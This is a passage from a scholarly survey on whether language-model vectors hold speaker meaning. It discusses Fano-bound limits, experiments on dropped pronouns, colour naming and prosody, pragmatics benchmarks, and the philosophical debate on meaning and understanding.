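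Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, note that the conditions of the proof hold for GPT-2. They reconstructed texts from the last-layer vectors of the smallest GPT-2, using the vector at every position. With their most thorough settings, they recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-piece passages exactly. Most failures involved common function words, whose starting vectors lie close to many others.

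For the vector at the end of an utterance, H(M | Z) therefore equals H(M | U), so any limit comes from the words themselves. A small classifier with limited training data may still fail to extract the information the vector contains.

### When a near miss counts

Exact recovery is a strict standard for many meanings, such as the particular drink a speaker has in mind. In Cheng and Cotterell's second theorem, meanings such as colours are therefore points in a space, and a guess is correct if it lies within a distance ε of the real meaning.

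Fano's inequality requires a finite list of possibilities, so they choose as many grid points as will fit with at least 2ε between any two, and assign each meaning to its nearest grid point. They then apply the first theorem to the problem of identifying the right grid point.

The step from there back to the original question has a gap. Cheng and Cotterell assume that a guess within ε of the real meaning must have the same nearest grid point as that meaning. Scarlett and Cevher present the standard form of this argument, where the step is valid because the true value is itself a grid point. The step fails when the meaning lies between two grid points.

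For example, suppose meanings are numbers from 0 to 2 and ε is 0.5, so the grid points are 0, 1 and 2. A speaker means either 0.49 or 0.51, equally often, and uses the same word for both. The nearest grid points are 0 and 1, so the word leaves one bit of uncertainty about the grid point, and the largest accuracy that satisfies the formula is 0.77. But a listener who always guesses 0.5 is right every time, because the guess is always within 0.01 of the speaker's meaning.

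The general idea still holds, because words that leave a wide range of meanings open must limit how well anyone can guess the meaning, even approximately. Scarlett and Cevher describe a version for continuous quantities that avoids the grid by comparing the size of the whole space with the size of the region one guess can cover. This version requires all values to be equally likely, which is seldom true of what people talk about. Cheng and Cotterell's second formula therefore gives estimates, without the guarantee of the first theorem.

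### Artificial languages

Cheng and Cotterell first tested the formulas on invented languages in which words and context together always settle the meaning. One set of six languages has ten meanings, ten contexts and 15 one-symbol utterances. Ten of the symbols each have a fixed meaning. The meaning of the other five depends on the context, and without it, each is equally likely to have any of the ten meanings.

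The six languages differ in how often speakers use the fixed symbols. For each language, the researchers trained small neural networks on 10,000 pairs of utterance and meaning, without the context. The networks' accuracy stayed below the ceiling in every language.

The first theorem is a mathematical result, so this experiment could not have refuted it. But the design does allow an exact comparison of the ceiling with the best possible accuracy, since a perfect listener gets every fixed symbol right and one in ten of the others:

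| Share of fixed symbols | Best possible accuracy | Fano ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 40% | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ceiling is exact at the two extremes and up to 20 points too high in between. Natural languages mix clear and ambiguous utterances in much the same way, so the ceiling is probably too high for them too.

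In a second set of languages, meanings were points in a square, and a guess counted as correct if it fell within a small distance of the right point. The accuracies again stayed below the maximum given by the formula. However, the researchers placed every meaning within 0.1 of a grid point, which largely avoids the cases in which the second theorem can fail.

### Dropped pronouns in Chinese subtitles

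Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun that the listener can work out. A friend who is asked "Have chewing gum?" after dinner will understand "Do you have chewing gum?" Cheng and Cotterell used television subtitles that Wang and colleagues had published in 2018 with the missing pronouns marked. They kept the 904,996 lines with exactly one pronoun, spoken or dropped. The speaker had dropped it in 184,092 of these lines (20.3%). The task was to identify the intended pronoun from 12 options.

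They used six models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters:

| Trained on text | Trained on text and images |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 14B | Qwen-2.5 VL 7B |
| Llama-3 8B | LLaVA 1.5 7B |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 12B |

The researchers took each model's vector for the last piece of the line, which can reflect the whole line. They trained small classifiers on these vectors for a sample of 50,000 lines, tried every layer and many settings, and reported the best test result.

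The baseline was a simple rule that selects the pronoun in the line if there is one and otherwise defaults to 我 ("I"), the most frequent pronoun. It is right 85% of the time, but almost all of its correct answers come from lines that contain the pronoun. On lines with a dropped pronoun, it is right only about a quarter of the time.

None of the models did considerably better than the baseline. The vision-language models brought no notable improvement, although they had been trained partly on images. In the test they received only the words, and their training could not supply what was on screen in a particular scene.

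The paper gives the ceiling as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another, an unimportant difference. For both figures, Cheng and Cotterell count 13 possible forms for an utterance, the 12 pronouns and the dropped pronoun. On that count, all the uncertainty comes from lines with a dropped pronoun, and either figure implies between 2.6 and 3 bits for each of them.

The models received the whole line, and its other words can also be clues. A verb such as "apologise", for example, fits some pronouns better than others. The true ceiling for a reader of the whole line must therefore be at least as high as the published figure and could be higher. If "I" is also the most common of the dropped pronouns, the baseline is already the best strategy for someone who knows only which of the 13 forms a line has. The gap between 0.85 and 0.93 would then exist only because Fano's inequality gives a loose bound,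 and that person could not close it.

The models did not beat the baseline, which suggests that a subtitle line on its own usually contains little evidence about its missing pronoun, or at least little that these classifiers could find.

### Naming colours

For approximate meanings, Cheng and Cotterell used a game from a 2017 study by Monroe and colleagues. A speaker and a listener see the same three colour chips, and only the speaker knows which is the target. The speaker types a description, such as "Darkish red", and the listener picks a chip. The researchers kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly.

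They represented each colour by three coordinates, chosen so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look, and rescaled each coordinate to run from 0 to 1. The classifiers had to predict the target's coordinates from a model's vector for the description, without the chips. With a tolerance of 0.2, the ceiling was 0.70, and all six models scored below it.

In a game where a listener has to pick out a colour chip, "the darker one" is enough because the listener can see the alternatives. The same words give a reader who can't see the chips hardly any idea of the colour.

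The figure of 0.70 is less firm than the proof of the first theorem would suggest, even apart from the gap in the second. There are too many possible descriptions to count how often each goes with each colour, so Cheng and Cotterell trained another classifier to predict the grid point from the description and used its average loss to estimate the uncertainty. An imperfect classifier overstates the uncertainty, which makes the ceiling too low. But their estimate also included the classifier's training data, which tends to make the ceiling too high.

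They tried tolerances from 0.01 to 0.75, and the accuracies stayed below the ceiling at all of them. The ceiling was very loose for small tolerances, and a word such as "purple", which covers a range of shades, shows why. At a tolerance of 0.01 the grid has 3,253 points. If "purple" could equally well mean any of ten of them, the best guess would be right 10% of the time, but Fano's inequality would allow up to 78%.

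### Earlier dialogue and the limits of the tests

All these tests used a single line or message without the surrounding conversation. In the subtitle experiment, C therefore includes everything else in the programme, some of which is text. If one character asks "Where's your brother?" and another answers "Gone to bed", the previous line supplies the missing "he". A model given both lines would have a good chance of recovering it.

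A GPT-2 vector computed with earlier dialogue, as in Chuang and colleagues' study, includes some of what the theorem counts as context. The theorem still applies if U stands for all the text the model received. Extra text never raises the average uncertainty, so the ceiling for these vectors is at least as high as for the utterance alone.

GPT-2 computes a word's vector from the text up to and including that word, so for "bank" in "The bank was steep" it uses only "The bank" from that sentence. A published upper limit on how much of a speaker's meaning whole utterances can carry therefore does not apply to the word vectors in the pronunciation studies. The limit for those vectors could be higher or lower, depending on whether the information gained from earlier dialogue outweighs the information lost by leaving out later words.

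Cheng and Cotterell also acknowledge that they lacked the computing resources to test models larger than 14 billion parameters, which may come closer to the ceiling. They note that they measured only whether a classifier can decode a meaning from a model's vectors, not whether the model uses that information when it produces text. They add that a close link between words and meanings may explain why text-only models do well on some tests of implied meaning.

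### An earlier proof about denotation

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) had already proved a different limit in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, responding to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They studied denotation, the value an expression has, such as 8 for "2 + 6". Denotation is much closer to expression meaning than to speaker meaning.

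Their learner gets very strong help, because it can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any surrounding text. The idea comes from programming, where code often contains assertions such as "x equals 3" and programmers normally write only true ones. The learner understands the language, in their sense, if it can represent each expression in a way that lets it tell, in every context, whether two expressions are equal.

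The learner succeeds if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to the expression, then represents the expression by that string's position in the list. Equal expressions therefore get the same number.

A learner may be unable to work out meaning by asking questions if the values of expressions depend on context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages containing small programs that check whether a number n is less than a hidden number m. In one language m is infinite, so the check is always true. In every other language m is finite, so the check is false once n reaches m. Even if every check so far has been true, a learner that has asked finitely many questions can't rule out that m is one more than the largest n it tried. No algorithm can therefore represent the check correctly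 for every language in the family.

The result depends on requiring exact equality in contexts of unlimited size. If n can be at most a million, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough to find m, because each can halve the range. Merrill and colleagues say their proof does not cover natural languages, though they think a similar result probably holds for them. They also suggest that the values could stand for what speakers intend, and that the same impossibility would then follow even with truthful answers about those intentions.

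Merrill and colleagues' learner fails because it can never fully work out the language, whereas Cheng and Cotterell's listener may know the language completely and still fail because the speaker's words fit several meanings. Cheng and Cotterell's limit also comes in degrees, so researchers can estimate it for real data. Merrill and colleagues' 2021 result only distinguishes what is possible from what is impossible.

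Other assumptions about speakers lead to more favourable results for learning from text. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) assumes that speakers follow Grice and weigh how informative a sentence is against the effort of producing it. Such speakers have little reason to add a sentence that the earlier text already entails. The probabilities that an ideal model of their text assigns to the next sentence would therefore be evidence of which sentences follow from which. Entailment again depends on what sentences mean by convention, and this result leaves open what a particular speaker had in mind.

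## Do stronger models or richer context recover more of the speaker's intent?

Stronger models are better at saying what a speaker meant, and on some written tests they now do about as well as people. Richer context also helps, as long as it contains evidence of the speaker's intention and the model uses that evidence. Neither result shows that a single word's vector contains the intention, because a model answering a question about a remark can use far more text than GPT-2's vector for one word reflects.

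### Tests of implied meaning

*Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys the datasets that test language models on pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean. Many items concern implicature, which is what a speaker implies without stating it. A shopkeeper who is asked for paste and answers that he sells rubber cement implies that he has no paste. Other items concern presupposition, something that has to be true already for a remark to make sense. "Do you fancy another coffee?" presupposes that the listener has had one. The datasets also include indirect requests, such as "Can you open the window?", and ironic remarks, whose speakers mean roughly the opposite of what they say.

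Many tests build on Grice's maxims, the expectations that speakers will be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. A speaker who openly breaks one of them usually implies something beyond the literal meaning. A typical test item describes a situation, ends with a remark and offers four or five interpretations.

The early results are now mainly of historical interest. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) tested seven kinds of implied meaning. The largest models scored well and, like people, tended to choose the literal reading when they were wrong. They had more trouble with remarks that depended on someone breaking a social convention. Laura Ruis and colleagues reported in the same year that the way developers fine-tune a model affects how well it handles implicature. On *PUB* (2024), a collection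 of 14 tasks, models still scored below people, and scores varied widely from task to task.

Two later papers show that the answer depends on the test. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (Brglez and Vintar, 2025) adapts two existing tests to Slovene, one on irony, metaphor and humour and one on remarks that may break a maxim. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) puts the same everyday question into different situations. When a timid guest asks a host beside a draughty window "Don't you feel cold?", the right answer is a request to close the window. The wrong options are readings that would suit the question in other situations, so the question alone is not enough to identify the right one.

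| Test | People | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Irony, metaphor and humour in Slovene | not measured | 0.99 (GPT-5) |
| Remarks that may break a maxim, in Slovene | 0.85 | 0.83 (GPT-5-chat) |
| One question in different situations, 400 hard items | 0.88 | 0.67 (OpenAI's o3) |

There may be little room left to improve on the second test. Claude 3 Opus already scored 0.85 on the English version in 2024. For remarks that break the maxim of clarity, both people and GPT-5 matched the answer key only about two thirds of the time. In another item, the test-taker has to work out what a woman thought of her forest holiday when she says only "It was so green". Brglez and Vintar also warn that the original items may have been in the models' training data.

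The gap in the third row comes partly from how Arai and Ren chose the items. They kept only items on which at least four out of five readers agreed, so if the human score comes from the same readers, it could not have fallen below 0.8. They then picked the hard items partly because models disagreed with the readers on them. On the full set of 819 items, GPT-4o scored 82%.

The answer key is the readers' consensus. GPT-4o wrote each situation to convey a particular meaning, but on the hard items the consensus matched that meaning only 27% of the time. Because the remarks are invented, there is no speaker whose intention could determine the correct reading. The test therefore measures whether a model understands a remark as most readers do, which is related to recovering a speaker's intent but not the same.

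The models' mistakes still follow a pattern. In one item, an older sibling sees a younger one struggling with heavy groceries and asks if they need help. Readers took this as kindness, while a model chose the interpretation that the younger one obviously couldn't cope. Models also read too much into single details, such as a "sheepish" expression. Prompts that warned against these errors or laid out the reasoning steps raised GPT-5-nano's score on the full set from 41% to 73%, but hardly helped the larger models. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that GPT-4o reached human level on irony only with prompts based on theories such as Grice's.

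The format of the question can matter as much as the choice of model. *VakyArth* (2026) tests several Indian languages. In Hindi, Google's Gemma 4 correctly answered 91% of the multiple-choice questions on implicature but only 30% of the questions about whether one statement follows from another, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 scored 73% and 80%. In Punjabi, all five models interpreted an aunt's remark to a latecomer, "The VIP has arrived, now we can start the program", as a warm welcome. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) attributes models' weakness on indirect requests to a similar reliance on literal meaning.

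*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of measuring whether a model draws inferences such as "not all" from "some", using the probabilities it assigns to text and asking the model directly. Neither method was consistently better. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026), many models were better at judging whether a remark suited its context than at producing a suitable one.

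The scores in the table belong to models released in 2025, so they probably understate what the best models can do now.

### Beliefs in a model's internal vectors

Researchers train classifiers on a model's internal vectors to find where it holds the relevant information, since a correct answer doesn't show this. The closest such work to speaker intent concerns beliefs. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) uses false-belief stories, in which a character misses an event and therefore believes something the reader knows is false. The researchers trained a separate linear classifier on the output of every attention head in two models with 7 billion parameters. The outputs of many heads indicated what was true according to the whole story, and some also indicated what the character believed.

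The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing these vectors changed the models' answers, even on tasks the classifiers had not been trained on. It also reports that larger models and models trained to follow instructions represent beliefs more reliably. However, irrelevant changes in wording can disturb the representation of the character's belief, while the representation of what the reader knows is fairly stable. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found information about a character's belief in many attention heads of LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that processes video as well as text.

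Such studies need to change the vectors because, as Millière points out, a classifier shows at most what information a model could use, and only an intervention can show that the model does use it. But if changing the vectors at a single layer has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model ignores the information there. *Stories in Space* (2026) changed a model's vectors at one layer, where its classifiers worked about as well as at any other, and the model's behaviour stayed the same because the change faded within a few layers. Changing the vectors across a range of layers did affect the output.

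These findings do not carry over directly to what somebody meant by "coffee". The stories state or imply what each character saw, so a careful reader can work out the character's belief from the text. A speaker who says "coffee" and is thinking of an espresso may give no such clues. The studies also test for a fact about the whole story, not whether the vector for one word contains what the speaker meant by it.

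### Earlier text and the identity of the speaker

Surrounding text does help to interpret single words. Aina, Brochhagen and Boleda, in *Modeling word interpretation with deep language models*, combined two vectors from the same model. One was the word's fixed starting vector, *l*. The other, *e*, represented what the model expected at that position when the word itself was hidden. In the models they used, as in GPT-2, the prediction step compares *e* with every word's starting vector, so the two can be averaged:

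interpretation = (1 − α) × *e* + α × *l*

The weight α ranges from 0, which uses only the expectation, to 1, which uses only the word's own vector. They compared the words closest to the result with substitutes that at least six people had suggested for each word in its context. The combination matched people's suggestions better than either vector alone, and the best weight varied from case to case. In a sentence about a "team guy" with a role at a club, the expectation alone was enough to suggest "player". For "beach", the word's own vector did best. The test again measures how readers understand a word, since nobody asked the original writers what they meant.

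A 2019 study by Santiago Castro and colleagues found that the preceding lines of a conversation also improve the detection of sarcasm in whole remarks. Arai and Ren's items show why the speaker's identity matters. "Have you done your homework?" is an order when a stern father says it to a daughter who is playing a video game. When a panicked student says it to her classmates, she is in effect admitting that she hasn't done hers. But the speaker and the situation change together in these items, so the items do not show how much either contributes alone.

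### How much the voice overlaps with the words

Prosody is the pitch, loudness and timing of speech, including pauses. A transcript loses it, but part of it is predictable from the words. Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text*, measured the overlap as mutual information:

I(P; W) = H(P) − H(P | W)

Here P is a feature of how a narrator says a word, such as how long it lasts, and W is the text. The overlap is how much knowing the text reduces uncertainty about that feature. The researchers used 585 hours of English audiobooks and trained models to predict each feature from three amounts of text. The table gives the overlap in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits.

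| Feature | The word alone (fastText) | With the text before it (GPT-2) | With text on both sides (BERT and similar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Length per syllable | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Pause after the word | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Prominence compared with the last three words | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

If word lengths followed a bell curve, an overlap of 0.50 nats would mean the word alone accounts for about 63% of the variation in length, and 0.74 nats would raise this to 77%. Loudness depends much more on the surrounding text than on the word. Models that use text on both sides get some of their advantage from commas and full stops, which mark where a narrator is likely to pause. Audiobooks probably also show more overlap than conversation, since a narrator works out the delivery from the same text.

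The estimate for pitch looks too high. The method estimates that the word alone provides 9.1 nats, or 13 bits, of information about pitch. But a word cannot provide more information about pitch than it contains, which is only about 10 bits on average because words such as "the" and "of" make up so much of English text. The method probably overestimates how much the pitch curves vary before the word is taken into account.

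### What the voice adds

The part of prosody that does not overlap with the text could be about anything, including the speaker's mood or a sore throat. Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, therefore chose particular aspects of meaning and measured how much a recording reveals about each, compared with its transcript. If Y is the aspect, A the recording and T the transcript, the amount that only the sound conveys is

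I(Y; A | T) = H(Y | T) − H(Y | A)

This works because a recording also contains the words. To estimate the two uncertainties, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on transcripts and the speech-recognition model Whisper on recordings. They used lines from television comedies to study sarcasm, and podcasts to study emotion and whether a sentence is a question. The figures below are in bits, and some are calculated from ratios that the paper reports.

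| | Total uncertainty | Removed by the transcript | Removed by the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic or not | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Which of ten emotions | about 2.5 | under 0.05 | about 0.5 |
| Question or not | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.65 |

If two answers are equally common and every guess is equally sure, 0.02 bits corresponds to guessing right about 58% of the time, and 0.22 bits to about 77%. The transcript is much more informative for questions because word order usually identifies them, even though the researchers had removed the question marks.

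Each item was a single sentence, and Yadavalli and colleagues expect earlier dialogue to raise the transcript's share considerably. A sentence like "I really love this place!" is hard to judge alone but easy to judge after two minutes of complaints about the place. They expect the sound of earlier sentences to add less.

The text model's weakness probably accounts for part of the gap. The researchers trained it on only a few hundred comedy lines, and a poor classifier overstates how much uncertainty the words leave about the speaker's intent. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, tested Qwen3-Omni, a larger model that accepts both text and sound, on an expanded version of the English comedy data. Recordings alone beat transcripts alone by only 2.2 points on F1, a score that penalises both missed sarcasm and false alarms.

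### Models that take speech as input

Stress is a good test of whether a model uses the voice, because it can change what a speaker means while the words stay the same. Stressing "I" in "I didn't take your book" suggests that somebody else took it, while stressing "book" suggests that the speaker took something else. For *StressTest*, Yosha, Maimon and Adi (2025) had an actor record such sentences, each with a particular meaning in mind. The right answer is therefore the meaning the speaker intended, which is known in few tests. The models had to choose between two interpretations.

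| Input | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | people | 92.6% |
| Recording | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.5% |
| Recording | GPT-4o's audio version | 68.8% |
| Transcript with the stressed words marked | GPT-4o | 86.2% |

Most of the other speech models scored close to 50%, about what guessing would give. GPT-4o did much better with a transcript that marked the stress than with the recording, so the difficulty seems to be mostly in detecting the stress rather than working out what it implies. A small speech model that Yosha and colleagues trained on about 17,000 artificial recordings also reached 86.2%.

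Audio can help a model detect sarcasm, but the model may misinterpret the speaker's pitch and pauses. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, adding the recording to the transcript raised the average F1 for sarcasm by between 1.0 and 6.8 points, but Qwen3-Omni also produced more false alarms. The errors clustered on speech with high pitch and irregular pauses, although sarcastic lines in the English data had lower pitch than other lines. When the researchers altered only the pitch and pauses of sincere recordings, the models classified up to 60% of them as sarcastic. The same changes also misled Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

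Other models follow the text when it conflicts with the voice. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) gives the example of a model that had the recording of an angry, sarcastic line about a "fantastic" party but labelled it as excitement. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) paired recordings with text that contradicted them, such as a woman's voice with a claim that the speaker was a man. On average, six models followed the text in 78% of these cases.

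They then looked inside one of these models, Qwen2-Audio. A linear classifier identified the speaker's gender perfectly from layer 13 of the part that processes sound, and the information was still there when it reached the language model, but the model answered according to the text. When the researchers blocked attention from the generated words to the false claim in layers 10 to 21 of the language model, the share of free-form answers that followed the text fell from 100% to 38%. In multiple-choice questions, blocking the direct link between the claim and the answer in all 32 layers made no difference. The experiment clearly shows that a model's vectors can contain information that its answers do not reflect. However, ordinary transcripts seldom contain such blunt falsehoods, so the 78% does not show how often models ignore the voice in normal use.

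Adding voice information to a text model can require fairly few resources. The system in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) gives a text model one extra vector that summarises the prosody. After training on about 1,000 hours of audio, it outperformed the other speech models tested on tasks that depend on tone of voice. Using more than one prosody vector brought only a modest further gain.

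### Images and what stays private

There is less evidence about images. Cheng and Cotterell gave the vision-language models they tested only words, so their results don't show whether seeing the scene helps. *ProSarc* (2026) describes a system that detects sarcasm from sound alone. People reviewed the 50 clips for which its predictions were least certain and found that 24% could not be understood without visual cues. The proportion is probably lower among ordinary clips.

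The coffee question shows what each source might contribute:

| Source | What it could settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier dialogue | The speaker has given up milk, so a cappuccino is unlikely | Whether they want an espresso or a filter coffee |
| Who is speaking | This colleague nearly always orders an espresso | Whether today is an exception |
| An image | The speaker is putting on a coat, so the offer is to go out | Which drink they have in mind |
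| The voice | Stress on "you" suggests that the others have already been asked | Whether the offer is sincere or merely polite |

Even all four together may not be enough. If the speaker has not mentioned the espresso or done anything that points to it, no recording or transcript contains the answer, and a stronger model cannot supply it. Knowing the speaker's habits makes a guess more reliable but does not show what the speaker has in mind this time.

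People can put private information into words, but much of it may get lost. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) used language models to simulate a game in which three "directors" each know one side of a Lego structure and tell a builder what to do. A builder who could see every side and worked alone finished 92% to 93% of the structure. When directors had to give the instructions, the builder finished only 40% to 46%, even though every player could still see every side. Communication does not explain the whole drop, because the lone builder also received a list of three suitable moves each turn.

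In a recording of people playing the same game, a director described a block without giving the colour of the one beneath it. The builder asked for the colour and could act once another director answered "green". Similarly, someone who is offered a coffee can ask which kind.

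## Is what these vectors hold properly called meaning?

People who agree about every measurement can still disagree about whether a vector holds a word's meaning, partly because they use "meaning" for different things. If a word's meaning is a summary of how people use it, even a fastText vector plausibly holds it. If meaning is the intention behind a particular remark, a vector computed from the text alone may miss it. They also disagree about facts, such as what a program can learn by predicting words.

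### Meaning as a summary of use

Vectors capture the content of ordinary words well, but they represent poorly words such as "every" and "not" and the logical relations between sentences, such as whether one follows from another. Formal semantics, which translates sentences into logic, has the opposite strengths. It defines meaning through reference (which things a word picks out) and truth conditions (what the world must be like for a sentence to be true). Many researchers have therefore tried to combine the two, as Millière describes.

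Westera and Boleda think that vectors need no such help as a model of expression meaning. Their argument has four premises:

1. Expression meaning is what all uses of an expression have in common, and it gives a listener a starting point for interpreting any one of them.
2. The uses of a word share no definition and do not divide into a fixed list of senses.
3. A static vector is an abstraction over all the uses of a word in a collection of text.
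4. Reference, truth and entailment belong to what speakers do with expressions, so a model of expression meaning does not have to account for them.

They conclude that static vectors can be a fully adequate model of what words mean by convention.

The second premise comes from Wittgenstein, who pointed out that no single feature unites everything people call a "game". Westera and Boleda reject the possible reply that a sentence means what a typical speaker would mean by it. A typical speaker who says "Jack and Jill got married" means that they married each other. If that were part of the sentence's own meaning, adding "to each other" would be redundant and adding "to their respective childhood friends" would be a contradiction. Neither is the case, so the typical reading is not the expression meaning.

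The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Westera and Boleda sum it up in the slogan "words don't refer, speakers do", an idea they take from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. They argue that a community's frequent use of "cat" to refer to cats is enough to explain why somebody can use the word that way, and that assuming the word itself also refers to cats explains nothing more.

On this view, the vector for "cat" models the word, not the animal. Someone with the concept of a cat knows about fur, four legs and meowing, while someone with the concept of the word "cat" knows that it is a common noun, that it rhymes with "hat" and what people use it for. Being a cat entails being an animal, but being the word "cat" does not entail being the word "animal". Westera and Boleda therefore object to methods that adjust vectors to reflect entailments like the one from being a cat to being an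 animal. The adjustment may make the vectors more useful for some tasks, but it makes them a worse model of expression meaning.

A serious objection is that people understand sentences they have never heard before. This suggests that word meanings combine by rule into sentence meanings, and vectors alone do this badly for long sentences. Westera and Boleda reply that what people understand on hearing a new sentence is what some speaker would mean by it. If the sentence is about a cat and a mouse, for example, a listener might first work out which ones the speaker has in mind, and only then combine the parts of the sentence. This reply shows that the objection is inconclusive but doesn't refute it, because listeners may combine some word meanings before they consider the speaker, in which case word vectors are incomplete without a method of combining them.

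### Where a contextualised vector falls

Westera and Boleda's argument covers vectors that stay the same in every context. In a transformer those are the starting vectors, and Westera and Boleda place expression meaning in a network's first layer. The vectors in later layers behave differently, as three uses of "married" show. In the table, A and B are two different vectors from the same layer of GPT-2.

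| What the speaker writes | What the speaker means | Vector for "married" |
|---|---|---|
| Jack and Jill got married | to each other | A |
| Jack and Jill got married | each to someone else | A |
| Jack and his sister Jill got married | each to someone else | B |

The expression meaning of "married" is the same in all three rows, but GPT-2's vector changes in the last row because "his sister" comes before the word. The speaker's meaning changes between the first two rows, but the vector does not. A contextualised vector is therefore more specific than expression meaning but can still not reflect what the speaker meant.

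At best, such a vector represents what the text so far makes likely, given how people write. For the first two rows, that is probably close to what a typical speaker would mean, a notion that Westera and Boleda reject as an account of expression meaning. But the vector may represent more than one reading. GPT-2 has to give probabilities to several continuations, including "to their childhood friends", so it would benefit from representing the less likely reading too.

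Westera and Boleda also point out that an empty context is still a context, and not the most typical one. A researcher who gives GPT-2 an isolated sentence gets vectors for that sentence as the opening of a text. These are no closer to a context-free meaning than vectors for the same sentence in the middle of a conversation.

Westera and Boleda accept that a network can go on from word vectors to represent speaker meaning. In their example, a network combines the word vectors of a description with a picture to find the object that the speaker described. A text-only model has only the words, so its vectors can represent speaker meaning partially at most.

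Studies of single words face another problem. In a footnote, Westera and Boleda doubt that one can generally assign a speaker meaning to each word of an utterance. Someone who uses the word "fancy" to offer a coffee has an intention in making the offer, but probably no separate one for that word. If so, a study that treats a word's vector as approximating "the speaker's meaning" of that word assumes a meaning that may not exist for every word.

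### Meaning as a link to intentions

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, reach a much less favourable conclusion about language models. They call anything observable about language "form", including sounds, printed marks and bytes. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation M between E, the set of expressions, and I, the set of communicative intents, which are the purposes for which people speak. M contains every pair (e, i) in which people can use the expression e to convey the intent i. "Do you fancy a coffee?" might be paired with the intent to offer a drink and also with the intent to arrange a private talk. Understanding is getting from e to i. Bender and Koller also recognise conventional meaning, but they require that one can interpret it, for example by testing a sentence for truth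 against a model of the world.

They argue that meaning links form to something outside language, and that a language model cannot learn meaning because it learns only by predicting form, and form alone contains too little evidence of that link.

To support the last premise, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

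In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus impersonating B can manage small talk with A because its replies only have to be coherent. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus writes "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to write that when A mentioned ropes and nails. A accepts the reply only because A supplies its meaning. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, Bender and Koller say the pretence would fail, since the octopus has never connected "bear" or "stick" with any real object.

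The story contains a claim about what to call meaning and a prediction about behaviour, and the prediction has not held up well. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 to complete a scene in which a survivalist advises a man who faces a bear with only sticks. In one completion, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" five times and never got "eight". They judged such sums to be beyond any pure language model. But OpenAI's GPT-3, which was released the same year as their paper and also learned only by predicting text, could add two-digit numbers almost without error after seeing a few examples.

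Current models would probably give A sensible advice, though most of them have also learned from human feedback and often from images, so they are not language models in Bender and Koller's strict sense. Success at arithmetic is a cleaner counterexample. Defenders of the argument could say that arithmetic is a special case because its regularities appear fully in text. That may be right, but the limit would then be narrower than the octopus story suggests.

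Bender and Koller give a similar example from programming, arguing that a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub, but has never seen a program run, should not be able to run one. Some readers objected that the code includes tests, which list inputs and the correct outputs. Bender and Koller replied that someone would have to build in the ability to recognise and interpret those tests. That seems too strong, because a model that predicts text does better if it predicts the listed outputs correctly, whether or not anyone has told it what tests are for.

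They also argue that a network's vectors are not themselves meanings, because the vectors lack the kind of interpretation that conventional meaning requires and are not enough to build a catapult. They grant that the vectors capture similarity between words and reflect meaning incompletely. Westera and Boleda could accept these points about the vectors but would deny that conventional meaning requires such an interpretation.

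Both pairs of researchers also appeal to Wittgenstein's idea that meaning depends on use. Westera and Boleda treat a word's distribution in text as a record of its use. Bender and Koller say that "use" refers to conveying intentions to real people, not to a word's distribution in a corpus.

### Whether "understanding" is one thing

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, reply that Bender and Koller treat meaning and understanding as single, uniform things, when each word covers a family of related abilities. They illustrate this with "door":

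| Kind of understanding | What it lets a person do |
|---|---|
| Structural | use "door" correctly in sentences and replace it with similar words |
| Referential | picture a door or point to one |
| Social | realise that someone who shouts "Door!" while carrying a heavy load wants help |
| Performative | open the door |

A text-only language model is meant to acquire structural understanding, and Sahlgren and Carlsson see no theoretical reason why this should not count as real understanding. They also suggest that with better evidence, such as 20 years of tapping a transatlantic internet cable, the octopus might well have something useful to say about bears and sticks, though it still could not recognise a bear.

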